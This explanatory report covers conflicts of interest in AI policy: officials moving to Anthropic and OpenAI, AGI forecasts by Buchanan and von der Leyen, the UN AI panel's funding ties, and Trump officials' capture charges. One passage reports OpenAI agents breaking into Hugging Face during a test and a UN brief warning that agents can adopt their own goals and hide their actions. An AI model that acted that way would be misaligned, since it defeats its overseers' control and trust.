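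The exception was Rabois's interests in the Khosla and Founders Fund portfolios, which the couple kept. Helberg thereby retained stakes in OpenAI, Anduril and SpaceX, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Palantir Adviser to Keep SpaceX, OpenAI Stakes in Trump Role* (2025). He acknowledged in the agreement that this created "a heightened risk of a conflict of interest" in several fields, including AI software. He promised not to take part in matters that would directly affect those companies, and State Department officials agreed to screen his work.

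Britain was stricter with Ian Hogarth, who had to sell his Anthropic shares. Helberg's recusal has the same weakness as Matt Clifford's, because a broad policy to expand the supply of chips and energy for AI could help OpenAI without requiring him to recuse himself. Nobody has shown that Helberg broke the agreement. Neither published document lists the decisions he has stood aside from, so outsiders can't judge how well the screening works.

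### Why the reaction was milder

Journalists and watchdogs examined Helberg about as closely as they had examined Horizon and RAND. In the RAND case, members of the House Science Committee and Senator Ted Cruz had also written letters demanding answers, but the AGI proposal seems to have prompted nothing comparable in Congress.

Part of the reason may be that RAND's drafts influenced an order that took effect, while the commission's idea was not carried out. Helberg's main tie was also public, whereas RAND's Jeff Alstott had asked people to keep his licensing plan off the internet. Advisers with a stake in a defence contractor are also common in Washington. Amey meant it as a criticism when he told The Intercept, "This is the way Washington works."

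The message about competing with China probably mattered more. Axios described a "broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China", so a senator who attacked the commissioners' motives would have risked looking soft on China. Few senators ran a similar risk by attacking effective altruists. Party loyalty explains less, because a Democrat had appointed Kuiken and a Republican had appointed Helberg.

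The difference in treatment is greatest between Helberg and Collin Burns, who served in the same administration. The State Department concluded that recusal would let Helberg do his job while his household kept a stake in OpenAI, but Burns reportedly lost his post because of a former employer.

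## Officials who warned of AGI and later joined Anthropic

Collin Burns had moved from Anthropic into government, while Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser for AI, moved from government to Anthropic. In March 2025, soon after leaving the White House, he told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein that AGI was probably only a few years off. By the end of May he was advising Anthropic.

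### Ben Buchanan's forecast

Klein called the episode "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Buchanan defined AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. He thought it would probably arrive during President Trump's second term, according to Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We’re Not Ready)*. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* gives the slightly looser forecast that transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade.

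The evidence that convinced Buchanan was largely public, although the title suggests that officials had secret proof. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he said he became convinced in 2018–2020, when researchers worked out the "scaling laws", which describe how AI models improve as developers train them with more computing power. A 2020 paper quantified this relationship, and the language model GPT-3 seemed to confirm it a few months later.

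Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic wrote that paper. Belshaw's *Heaven is high, and the emperor is far away* quotes Klein recommending Buchanan to listeners as someone who was not "being paid by the big A.I. labs" to predict AGI. But a listener who took the White House's view as an independent check on the labs would have been counting some of the same research twice. That doesn't make the research wrong, and Buchanan says the scaling laws have held since.

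The Biden administration had prepared mainly by trying to stay ahead of China and by hiring. It restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that agencies had probably hired more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build their AI capacity. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) reports that Biden directed the government in October 2024 to make more use of AI for national security, within limits meant to protect people's rights, and that in his last days in office he signed an order to speed up construction of data centres and clean power. It also reports that many of the new experts have since left or been fired.

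None of this was a plan for the arrival of AGI, and Buchanan didn't claim it was. He told Klein that one could follow the trend lines without a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028.

In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that there was almost no chance of AGI within two or three years. He listed faults he had first described in 2001, such as unreliable generalisation to cases unlike the training data, and said none had a principled solution. He also argued that the industry needs people to expect AGI in order to justify its valuations, and that it has fooled many officials who lack technical expertise. Marcus's deadline has not yet passed, but his examples came from models now long out of date.

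Marcus thought policies such as the chip controls rested almost entirely on AGI being near. Buchanan disagrees. He told ChinaTalk that the administration had justified the controls by citing the chips' other uses, including nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and that the controls would make sense even without AGI. He is probably right about the controls, although his own enthusiasm for them clearly owed a lot to his view of where AI was heading.

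The AI Now Institute cited the interview, but its complaint doesn't depend on the date. It argued that the race to AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about what existing AI is doing to people, and that Biden and Trump had both acted as the industry's "chief enabler".

### Four moves to Anthropic

| Former official | Government post | Work for Anthropic | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Buchanan | White House special adviser for AI | Outside adviser | By May 2025 |
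| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council coordinator for technology | Head of national security policy | By May 2025 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the US AI Safety Institute | Head of Beneficial Deployments | March 2025 |
| James Baker | Director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment | Strategist-in-residence | May 2026 |

In the essay with Collins, Buchanan disclosed his role with Anthropic in a parenthesis right after citing the company's figure for how much electricity AI would need. His main job is at Johns Hopkins University, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*. Chhabra's job at Anthropic is listed in his official biography for a congressional commission, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra* (2026). He previously led export control policy in government, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*.

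Elizabeth Kelly's move is the most awkward of the four. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that she left the institute in February 2025 and that, under her, it had reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. She joined Anthropic the month after she left, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* confirms her title.

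Baker ran his office, often called the Pentagon's think tank, from 2015 until the Trump administration temporarily closed it in 2025. Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning that America has "a tight time window to adapt" to AI. Baker thought people were paying too little attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves faster than their makers expect. He saw the greatest risk in whether present institutions could survive, which he said was one of the questions he had joined Anthropic to work on. He is also a senior fellow at a think tank, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Jim Baker*, so he may be introduced to audiences by either title.

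Only Buchanan clearly warned of AGI before joining Anthropic, and he had already left government when he gave the interview. Baker issued his warning as he joined. Chhabra and Kelly are known for their work on chips and testing, not for forecasts, so critics who group them with Buchanan are objecting more to their choice of employer than to any prediction.

### Moves to other companies

The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counted 22 senior Biden officials at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at Palantir. The OpenAI group included Sasha Baker and Katrina Mulligan, who both held senior posts at the Defense Department and now work on national security for the company.

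These are minimum figures because the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) covers only Biden officials at AI companies. The group admits that some career officials may have lost their government jobs in the Trump administration's cuts, but argues that they could have found work outside AI.

OpenAI has also hired from other governments, including George Osborne, a former British chancellor, to work with governments on AI infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025). In June 2026 it hired Dean Ball, a main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, according to The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026). If a job at a lab discredits an official's earlier advice, it discredits Ball's plan for faster AI development as well as Buchanan's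 forecast.

### What the law allows

The main limits on former officials are in section 207 of the federal criminal code. Someone who worked personally on a matter between the government and a specific company, such as a contract, can never represent anyone else before the government on that matter. For a year after leaving, senior officials also may not ask their old agency for official action on anyone else's behalf. For a few of the most senior, this ban lasts two years and also covers contact with top officials elsewhere in the executive branch.

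Biden's appointees had signed a pledge that extended the one-year period to two years. Trump rescinded the order that required the pledge on his first day back in office, so probably no one would enforce it.

The law restricts contact with the government, not employment, so Kelly could join Anthropic within weeks. She probably could not speak for the company to the government about the testing agreement, but she could tell her new colleagues how the institute's testers think. The permanent ban would not stop Chhabra from defending export controls he had designed, because they are general policy and don't involve a specific company. But as a deputy assistant to the president, he was probably senior enough that he had to wait a year before lobbying his old office about them. None of these limits stops a former White House official from lobbying Congress, writing essays or appearing on podcasts.

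While still in office, officials who are negotiating for a job must stand aside from matters that affect the prospective employer's finances. Those who file public financial disclosures must also notify their ethics office within three business days of starting negotiations. Agencies do not routinely publish these notices, so an outsider usually can't tell whether talks began before or after a decision that helped the company.

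### How to read the earlier warning

An official's later job doesn't change the strength of the evidence he cited, so Buchanan's work advising Anthropic has no bearing on the quality of the 2020 scaling paper. The job does matter to listeners who relied on his judgement because he seemed, as Klein had presented him, to have no stake in the answer.

How much an official's later job at Anthropic should raise suspicion about their warning depends on how often sincere officials take such jobs. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that hope of a job shaped an official's warning, and that 60% of officials who shade their warnings for this reason later join a lab. Learning that the official joined one should raise the listener's estimate to 40% if 10% of sincere officials also join labs, but only to about 14% if 40% of them do. The 40% rate seems closer to the truth for people who worry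 about AGI, because the labs do much of the work on it and Anthropic recruits people with that worry.

### Three explanations

The most damaging explanation is that the prospect of a job shaped the warning. The timing is consistent with this in Buchanan's case, since his work for Anthropic was first reported less than three months after the interview. An official could also be influenced without lying, by stressing the views a future employer would like and omitting the rest.

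A second possibility is that the official's beliefs led to both the warning and the job. In the summer of 2020, before Anthropic existed, Buchanan published an article in *Foreign Affairs* arguing that computing power mattered more than data in the competition over AI. His position on chips stayed the same afterwards. He helped design Biden's limits on sales to Gulf states, and in May 2025 he opposed Trump's deal to loosen them, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). But the 2020 article was about computing power and doesn't show that Buchanan already expected AGI by the end of the decade.

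Similar evidence exists for Baker, whose office described a "Cambrian explosion" in robotics and AI in a 2016 study. Officials who share these beliefs may also share professional ties. Buchanan and Chhabra had both worked at CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded. The Washington Examiner reports that Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, moved his Anthropic stake, by then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

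The third explanation is that Anthropic hired these people for access to government. This explanation concerns the company's motives, so it could be true alongside either of the others. If Anthropic wanted access to the Trump White House in 2025, these hires were a poor choice. Albergotti reported that White House officials complained in a meeting that Anthropic had hired Kelly and Chhabra. The Information reported that in June 2025 Anthropic was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job, then called it off and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration.

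The Revolving Door Project fears that former Biden officials could still be useful to Anthropic in Congress or under a future Democratic president. Later hires look more like a search for access. Chris Liddell, a senior official in Trump's first term, joined the board in February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*. By March the company had registered lobbyists from both parties, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026). It spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $2.22 million, according to the Revolving Door Project.

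The dates of the forecasts would best separate the first two explanations. If Buchanan's private forecasts became more alarming once he was discussing work with Anthropic, the job probably had some influence, whereas emails from 2022 with the same forecasts would largely rule that out. If other members of the small White House group that pushed for the chip controls never took money from a lab but still give similar forecasts, the money can't explain much. The hires' daily work would help show whether Anthropic wanted access to their former colleagues, and the four have different jobs. Chhabra works on policy that the government decides, while Kelly looks for socially useful applications of AI, which requires much less contact with her former colleagues.

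### David Sacks and the "Biden AI staffers"

On March 1, 2026, two days after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, David Sacks reposted an old interview with the investor Marc Andreessen. In it, Andreessen recalled Biden officials saying that two or three big companies would control AI under the government's protection. Sacks wrote that this was true and that "those Biden AI staffers" had gone to Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group that endorsed the post, reported that it had nearly 60 million views.

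Sacks was right that several people had quickly moved to Anthropic. But the group's article doesn't name the officials Andreessen met, so readers can't use it to check whether Anthropic hired those same people. Sacks also left out OpenAI, which has since turned out to employ more of Biden's former officials. According to MRC Free Speech America, he was still accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture later that month but allowed that its motives might be ideological. That is closer to the second explanation than to the first.

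Anthropic does not seem to have answered the post directly. In 2025 it declined to comment to Albergotti on the same complaint. That October, after criticism from Sacks, Amodei cited the company's hiring of senior former Trump officials as a sign that it could work with the administration, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). In March 2026 Josh Hodges, a former aide to the Republican House speaker who now sits on an Anthropic advisory council, told Fox News that the company was "putting America first" and that cutting it off "over vibes" would help China.

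Fox listed Republicans on Anthropic's staff alongside the Democrats. The list is good evidence against the charge that Anthropic is an arm of the Democratic Party, but not against the charge that it hires for access, since a company that wanted access whichever party won the next election would recruit from both.

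## The European Commission's forecast and a UN panel's funding ties

Critics could accuse Ben Buchanan of both repeating the labs' forecasts and later taking a lab's money. Two other cases raise these complaints separately. In 2025 scientists objected to where Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, got a forecast about AI, but nobody seems to have alleged that she had a financial stake in it. In 2026 a British newspaper, Byline Times, objected to a UN scientific panel's ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

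### A forecast in a budget speech

Von der Leyen made the forecast on May 20, 2025, in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025). Governments had committed about 90% of the EU's current €1.2 trillion budget when they negotiated it in 2019 and 2020, and she wanted the next budget to leave more room for surprises. She gave AI as one example. At the time of those negotiations, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

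She had been more careful in earlier speeches. In *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit* (2023), she said she did not know how close we were to machines that can reason, and that some people expected them in five years. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, given in Paris in February 2025, she told leaders that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year. Three months later, "some expect" had become "we expect". The forecast had hardly changed, but the Commission was now making it as its own, and people could reasonably ask what it was based on.

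The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, used the EU's rules on access to documents to ask the Commission for the basis of its forecast. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). The Commission cited its own services' professional knowledge and a review of scientific literature, and named four people. One was Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal. The other three, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, run companies that gain when people expect a lot from AI.

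RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports that the ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman after noticing that at least one link in the answer had come from ChatGPT. The Commission replied that its staff use AI under human oversight. The complaint was about undisclosed use of AI, but the link is also weak evidence that officials went looking for sources after the speech. If someone had checked the claim in May, the Commission should have had the references on file. However, an official might have used ChatGPT to find a link to a document they already knew.

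### The scientists' letter

On November 10, 2025, 73 scientists from Europe, Britain and North America asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later more than 200 people had signed, including Kris Shrishak of the ICCL and Abeba Birhane, who also worked on *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. Two of the first signers belonged to the UN's high-level advisory body on AI, according to a news summary posted by saubeidl. The signers described themselves as experts in AI "and its societal impacts", so their number doesn't show how many studied what AI systems can do.

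They called the statement "unscientific and inaccurate" in the letter, which the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces. They wrote that the executives' statements were marketing, driven by a profit motive and ideology "rather than empirical evidence and formal proof". The National (2025) reported that they also thought the Commission could undermine its own ability to regulate technology companies by relying on those companies' executives, and that baseless hype was feeding a speculative bubble.

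The point about regulation is the most serious, because the Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against some of the same companies. If its officials get their understanding of the technology from Altman and Amodei, they will find it harder to notice when either is wrong.

But the signers named only the three executives and left out Bengio, a scientist who was much the hardest of the four to dismiss as a salesman. The executives had an obvious interest in optimism, so the forecast's credibility depended mostly on him. Also, no one can offer "formal proof" of a forecast, including one that AI will stay well short of human reasoning.

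The Commission told RTÉ, in *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, that it was not predicting human-level AI the following year, only saying that progress had been faster than older forecasts suggested and that planners should prepare for different scenarios. This is a good defence of a flexible budget, but it does little to defend von der Leyen's wording "we expect", because she could have argued for such a budget just as well with "some expect".

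Part of the dispute was about von der Leyen's wording. She said AI would "approach" human reasoning, but MLex's summary had her saying that AI would reach it, and saubeidl's had her predicting parity with human intelligence. *President of European Commission expects human-level AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also overstated her forecast in its title. The Commission was entitled to deny that it had predicted human-level AI, because a machine can approach human reasoning and still fall some way short, but this vagueness also makes the forecast hard to prove wrong.

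### Badly sourced and roughly right

Von der Leyen's forecast was badly sourced when she made it. One scientist and three executives with a stake in the matter are not a fair sample of expert opinion, and she didn't tell her audience that she was relying on them.

The forecast has held up well nonetheless. By late 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finished programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Approach" is, if anything, too weak a word for these results. The same systems still did plenty of ordinary professional work worse than a competent person, so the bolder claim that AI matched people at every kind of work, which von der Leyen had not made, was harder to defend.

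The signers called her statement inaccurate seven weeks before the year in question began, so they were making a forecast too. Theirs has held up less well than hers, especially if they cited a scientific consensus against parity before 2050, as saubeidl's summary says.

None of this makes her method good. An official who takes forecasts from sellers can only be as accurate as they are, and has no warning when they are wrong. The signers' advice to look for impartial evidence was sound, even though their own expectation looks wrong.

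Poor sourcing also doesn't establish capture. Nobody has shown that Altman, Amodei or Huang asked for the speech, and a more flexible EU budget would not obviously enrich them. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, argue that the same speculation has shaped policy. They quote the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and point to the EU's aim of tripling its data centre capacity in five to seven years. Nvidia would benefit from that expansion. But a government might want data centres for industrial reasons without believing in AGI, and Shrishak and Birhane don't trace the target to anything an executive said.

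The Commission has since gathered better evidence. In July 2026 its AI Office published findings from more than 100 experts on frontier AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026). The office also published the full membership of its expert forum, so outsiders can see whom it consults. They may still want to know who pays those experts, the question Byline Times raised about the UN.

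### The UN panel and Byline Times

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to give governments evidence about AI's opportunities and risks. Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that its 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates and serve for three years in a personal capacity. They are unpaid, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a UN briefing. In March 2026 they elected two co-chairs: Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Bengio, the scientist the Commission had cited.

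On September 21, 2026, the UN Scientific Panel on AI released its first brief, on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. It added that stopping this one break-in did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

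Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed", in an article headlined *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*.

No other outlet appears to have confirmed the story, so it is weak evidence against any particular member. How serious the story is also depends on which kind of conflict the UN meant. Almost any group of 40 AI experts will have some conflicts of interest, and a UN official who says that members declared theirs and the UN dealt with them is describing a working system. It would be far more damaging if the newspaper had found interests that members hid or the UN missed.

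### Ties on the public record

Anyone can check some of the panel's connections without relying on Byline Times. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists people who work for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Google is one in Anthropic, so at least two members work for companies that financed those labs, by investing rather than donating. No one on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

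The panel's funders are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, according to Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published more than two months before Ahmed's story. They complained that the panel had given no amounts or conditions for this money, but added that the gap was "not evidence of capture".

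Bengio has a more direct link to a frontier lab. LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, has a grant of up to £697,756 from the Alignment Project, the British research fund whose backers include Anthropic, and he sits on the fund's advisory board. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that the government was asked about this in the House of Lords. It answered that the board has no role in choosing grants, but did not say what interests board members had declared or whether any had recused themselves. Kahl treats these as questions for the institution and makes no allegation against Bengio. Anthropic is one of several backers, and nobody has shown that its money reached LawZero.

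The harshness of the panel's September brief is good evidence that the panel isn't protecting OpenAI, despite ties like these. The panel wrote that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a warning OpenAI's investors would not have welcomed. But the brief is no evidence about whether the panel's members lean towards the views of people who fund work on AI risk. A donor that had paid for safety work at a lab, as Open Philanthropy did at OpenAI, would be pleased to see a UN panel share its fears. Critics who see every such warning as criti-hype would not even accept that the brief shows the panel isn't protecting OpenAI. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, calls existential risk warnings "free advertising" for the industry.

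### What the panel discloses

The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* says members must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. Kahl reports that the UN assessed these declarations before nominating anyone and agreed on recusals where necessary, and he cites this as an example of good practice. But the panel did not include the declarations in its July 2026 *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, so readers had to trust that the UN had assessed them properly. Tucker and colleagues compare this with the practice of other scientific bodies.

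| Body | Treatment of experts' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Publishes each member's declaration in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization | Discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them |
| UN panel on AI | Requires declarations, but printed none in its first report |

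The weakness goes back to the panel's founding. Governments could not agree on detailed rules and passed a vague resolution instead, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. At the IPCC, by contrast, all member states decide the conflict-of-interest policy together.

Tucker and colleagues had ties of their own. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published their article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses both facts at the end, so readers can decide how much they matter. Tucker and colleagues want roughly the same disclosure from the panel's members.

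### Footnotes and registers

Von der Leyen could have addressed most of the complaint about her in a few footnotes by naming Bengio, citing a survey of researchers, and noting that many of them disagreed. Publishing her shareholdings would not have helped, because nobody had objected to them.

The UN panel needs to disclose its members' ties and how it handles them. Tucker and colleagues ask it to publish every member's declaration and set up a standing committee with recusal rules. They want its backers to pay into a common pool, so that no piece of work is tied to a single government's money. They also want a firewall between the panel and its secretariat, which is coordinated by a UN office with its own views on AI policy. The panel responds that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve its findings.

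Balanced membership is difficult to arrange. The panel already has 19 women and 21 men from every UN region, including a philosopher of technology and an expert on children's rights as well as engineers. Tucker and colleagues still found that its first report emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered the harms of existing systems in little depth, much like the research of some of its most prominent members. They objected that the panel never explained how it had ranked its subjects and that it played down disagreements, noting only that "no member endorses every point". They did not doubt the prominent members' integrity.

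The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed allowing no more than three experts with industry ties in each working group, with a separate council to advise on industry's views. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that when the General Assembly later appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated. Removing that expert would not have satisfied Tucker and colleagues, and Ukraine might still have objected under a cap on industry experts.

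The UN panel also needed better sources. Its July report warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. The flyingpenguin blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* gives an example. The panel's account of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model cites two Anthropic pages and a post by Mozilla, which was taking part in Anthropic's programme for the model. The scientists had criticised von der Leyen for much the same fault, although a lab's technical report on its own model is better evidence than its chief executive's prediction.

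In June 2026, four campaign groups asked the European Commission to revoke the appointment of its new AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, as Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026) reports in *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission to revoke AI envoy appointment*. Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which has a large stake in the AI market.

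## The Trump administration's charge of capture, 2025 and 2026

Most people who had alleged capture were journalists, watchdogs or legislators, and they usually suspected someone in or near government. In October 2025 senior Trump administration officials began to make the charge themselves, first against a frontier lab and later against the donors behind AI safety work. By September 2026 they were treating calls for slower AI development as the product of a hostile ideology.

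### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

On October 13, 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He compared people thinking about AI to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. Clark argued that people who look closely at AI instead find a real creature that they do not fully understand.

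David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things and had backed SB 53, California's transparency law, only because Congress was slow. He would have preferred one federal standard, with thresholds to protect start-ups. He said AI should come with labels, as food, medicine and aircraft do. He also thought modest rules now could prevent a harsh reaction like the one that had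 held back nuclear power.

Sacks was right that Anthropic wanted regulation. It supported SB 53 and had repeatedly opposed a proposed ten-year federal block on state AI laws, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). But he gave no evidence that Anthropic wanted the rules to hurt start-ups, and SB 53 covered almost no start-ups. Anthropic's support for one Californian bill also does not make it responsible for what other states were doing.

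Sacks had a better argument against what he called a "patchwork" of state laws. Even if every state exempts small firms, a growing company has to track many different thresholds, which legislators can later lower. That is a good reason to want a single federal law. Clark said he also wanted one, so on this point they disagreed mainly about what should happen until Congress acted.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, soon joined in, complaining of an "AI safety industrial complex" that was using its influence in California to make law for the whole country. He said that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and were angry about losing influence. Reid Hoffman, an investor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm owned part of the company. That stake was a good reason to discount his praise, but Sacks instead attacked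 him for funding legal campaigns against Trump.

Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic and pointed out that the White House had recently approved the company's Claude app for government use. That was a fair reply in October 2025, but it would have been harder to make in April 2026, when the White House reportedly removed Collin Burns from the government's testing centre because he had worked at Anthropic.

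### Nirit Weiss-Blatt's funding maps

In November 2025 Sacks shifted his accusations from the company to the donors. He claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, and cited the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who had spent years mapping groups concerned with existential risk.

Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Weiss-Blatt had counted hundreds of groups promoting strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traced much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried. Together they had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI, and Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy was by far the largest source. Weiss-Blatt concluded that the movement was top-down rather than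 grassroots.

A map like this helps readers see when several institutes that give the same warning share a donor, as RAND, CSET and CNAS did. It also shows that the AI safety movement had rich patrons as it grew.

Sacks needed the map to prove much more than that. A grant shows that a donor liked a group's work, but not whether the group would have reached a different conclusion without the money. Two groups with the same donor may never have spoken to each other. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt believed. The map included university labs and blogs. The $1 billion that Sacks called "propaganda money" was for studying and reducing a risk, which includes technical research at the labs.

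Sacks's argument is weakest in its last step, from the money to public opinion. He cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in too many ways for the gap to show the effect of philanthropy. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which printed the same two figures, also reported that the American share had risen by four points since 2022, whereas a successful donor campaign to frighten Americans would be expected to lower it.

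Adelstein added that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the fears the billionaires were funding. He was only partly right, because many people evidently held both kinds of fear. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll from about the same time, which Android Central reported, 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity.

Others soon copied the method. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the conservative *Stanford Review*, alleged a "premeditated effort" to exploit the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Much of the evidence concerned two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, that had helped organise the July 2026 letter from lab employees. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, had held an account on the effective altruism forum since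 2015 and had worked for a philanthropy that received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund.

The other leader, Steven Adler, had given money to a political committee that Anthropic largely financed through another group. Wang also counted Adler's time at the Roots of Progress Institute as a link to effective altruism, which is odd, because the institute promotes enthusiasm for technological progress. Criteria this loose could link a great many people in San Francisco to one another.

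Wang also noted that Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and that Anthropic ranked among the top sources of campaign money for both. Such rankings usually combine donations from a company's political committee with those from its employees. The money is still relevant, but Lieu's press release cited the break-in as his reason, and OpenAI's agents, not effective altruists, had carried it out. People with a cause often use events that seem to support it, and they can do so without advance planning.

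### The campaign of September 2026

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, four days after Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He cited the attack by OpenAI's agents and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Sam Altman agreed that weekend, writing that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Elon Musk also supported a slowdown.

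Trump replied on Monday in a series of posts. He called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a hoax, and himself the "Hoax Buster". He alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, said only China was happy about it, and wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, noted that Trump grouped the warnings with climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments.

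That day Trump called Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, while Huang was being interviewed at a conference run by Sacks's podcast. Huang put him on speakerphone, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm about AI.

By Tuesday the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" from its chief technology officer's account. Emil Michael, who holds that office, also spoke of a "deep-rooted ideology" in a Fox News interview. He called the ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian", according to Forlini.

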